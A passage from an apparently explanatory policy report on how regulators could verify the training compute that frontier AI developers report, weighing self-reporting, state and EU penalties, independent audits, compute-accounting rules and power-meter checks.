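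Suppose the law required the cloud division to report anyway. The research division reports training a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and the cloud division reports giving the same team 100,000 H100 chips for 60 days. The mismatch is the same as in the rented case, and it would expose an honest mistake, such as a team forgetting to count its reinforcement learning. A lie would also require more people to cooperate, any of whom might object or talk.

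But the two divisions answer to the same chief executive, and the company's lawyers would probably compare the reports before filing either. If the company wanted to mislead the regulator, it would make the second report match the first. The second report would therefore be a useful internal control but weak independent evidence. It would be more valuable if officials could inspect the logs behind it, but most of the evidence would then come from the inspection.

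### Are penalties and a short list of developers enough?

The opposing view is that developers' own reports are sufficient. Very few companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations; the Bureau of Industry and Security put the number at 15 or fewer in 2024. Officials already know who these companies are and can contact them. A listed company with thousands of employees risks a lot by lying to a regulator in writing, and may gain very little. Google, for example, would presumably publish a model card for its next flagship model even if the operation count did not require one.

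This argument is good for well-known models far above a threshold. It is much weaker when a model is close to the threshold, where a slightly lower count could remove the duties, or when the company keeps the model to itself, so outsiders have no product to compare with its claim. Officials can also use a list of developers to see whom to ask, but the list doesn't show what each company has trained.

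State laws have weak penalties for companies that understate how many operations they used in training. Such a company could argue that the ban on false statements in California's SB 53 doesn't apply, because it covers only statements about catastrophic risk and safety frameworks. The company would still have broken the law by failing to publish the required documents, but the state would need the company's records to prove the true count. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed. The EU's rules are stronger because the Commission can demand the records and fine a company for misleading answers.

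The United Nations brief states flatly that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. For a hyperscaler's internal models, that seems right.

### Independent audits

An auditor could inspect the company's records without the government having to collect them. California twice considered requiring such audits. From 2028, the June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required a developer to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns. Instead, California and New York require large frontier developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

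Today's assessors mostly test what a model does. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) find in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most assessors rely on public information and public products. Companies that give deeper access usually do so under a private contract and can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes. Such an assessor might find that a model is dangerous without learning how many operations its training used.

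Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including models that it uses only internally. Auditors would see training processes and compute allocation, read governance records and interview staff. When a hyperscaler trains on its own chips, outsiders lack information about how it allocates compute. An auditor who saw how the company had used every large cluster over a year could check the runs it had declared and look for any missing from its reports.

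The paper sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. The second, a near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's own statements. Only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception, and the top two are not yet feasible. An audit in 2027 could therefore compare a reported operation count with the company's logs, which is more than any regulator now gets routinely, but the auditor would have to assume that the logs were broadly genuine.

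Auditors have a reason to please a company that chooses and pays them, so Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and research into other ways to pay auditors. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could benefit from more auditing. The proposal is still hard to dismiss for that reason, since companies in other industries routinely open confidential records to financial auditors.

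An auditor also needs to know which computation to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, that would let developers leave out discarded branches of training and some repeated computation. The paper argues that developers could then omit much of their development from regulation. In the EU, an auditor could apply the Commission's guidelines. California and New York have no comparable instructions, so an auditor there might confirm that every log was genuine and still be unable to say whether a model's training had exceeded 10^26 operations.

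Auditors could get closer to an independent record of a hyperscaler's own runs by comparing the company's logs with readings from a power meter that the company doesn't control. If the logs showed that a cluster had spent March serving customers, but the meter showed three weeks of power use typical of training, the auditor could ask the company to explain the difference. The outside auditors that the White House wants in place by 31 December could propose this method, as could the resident government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act, but someone would first have to show that it works in a real data centre.
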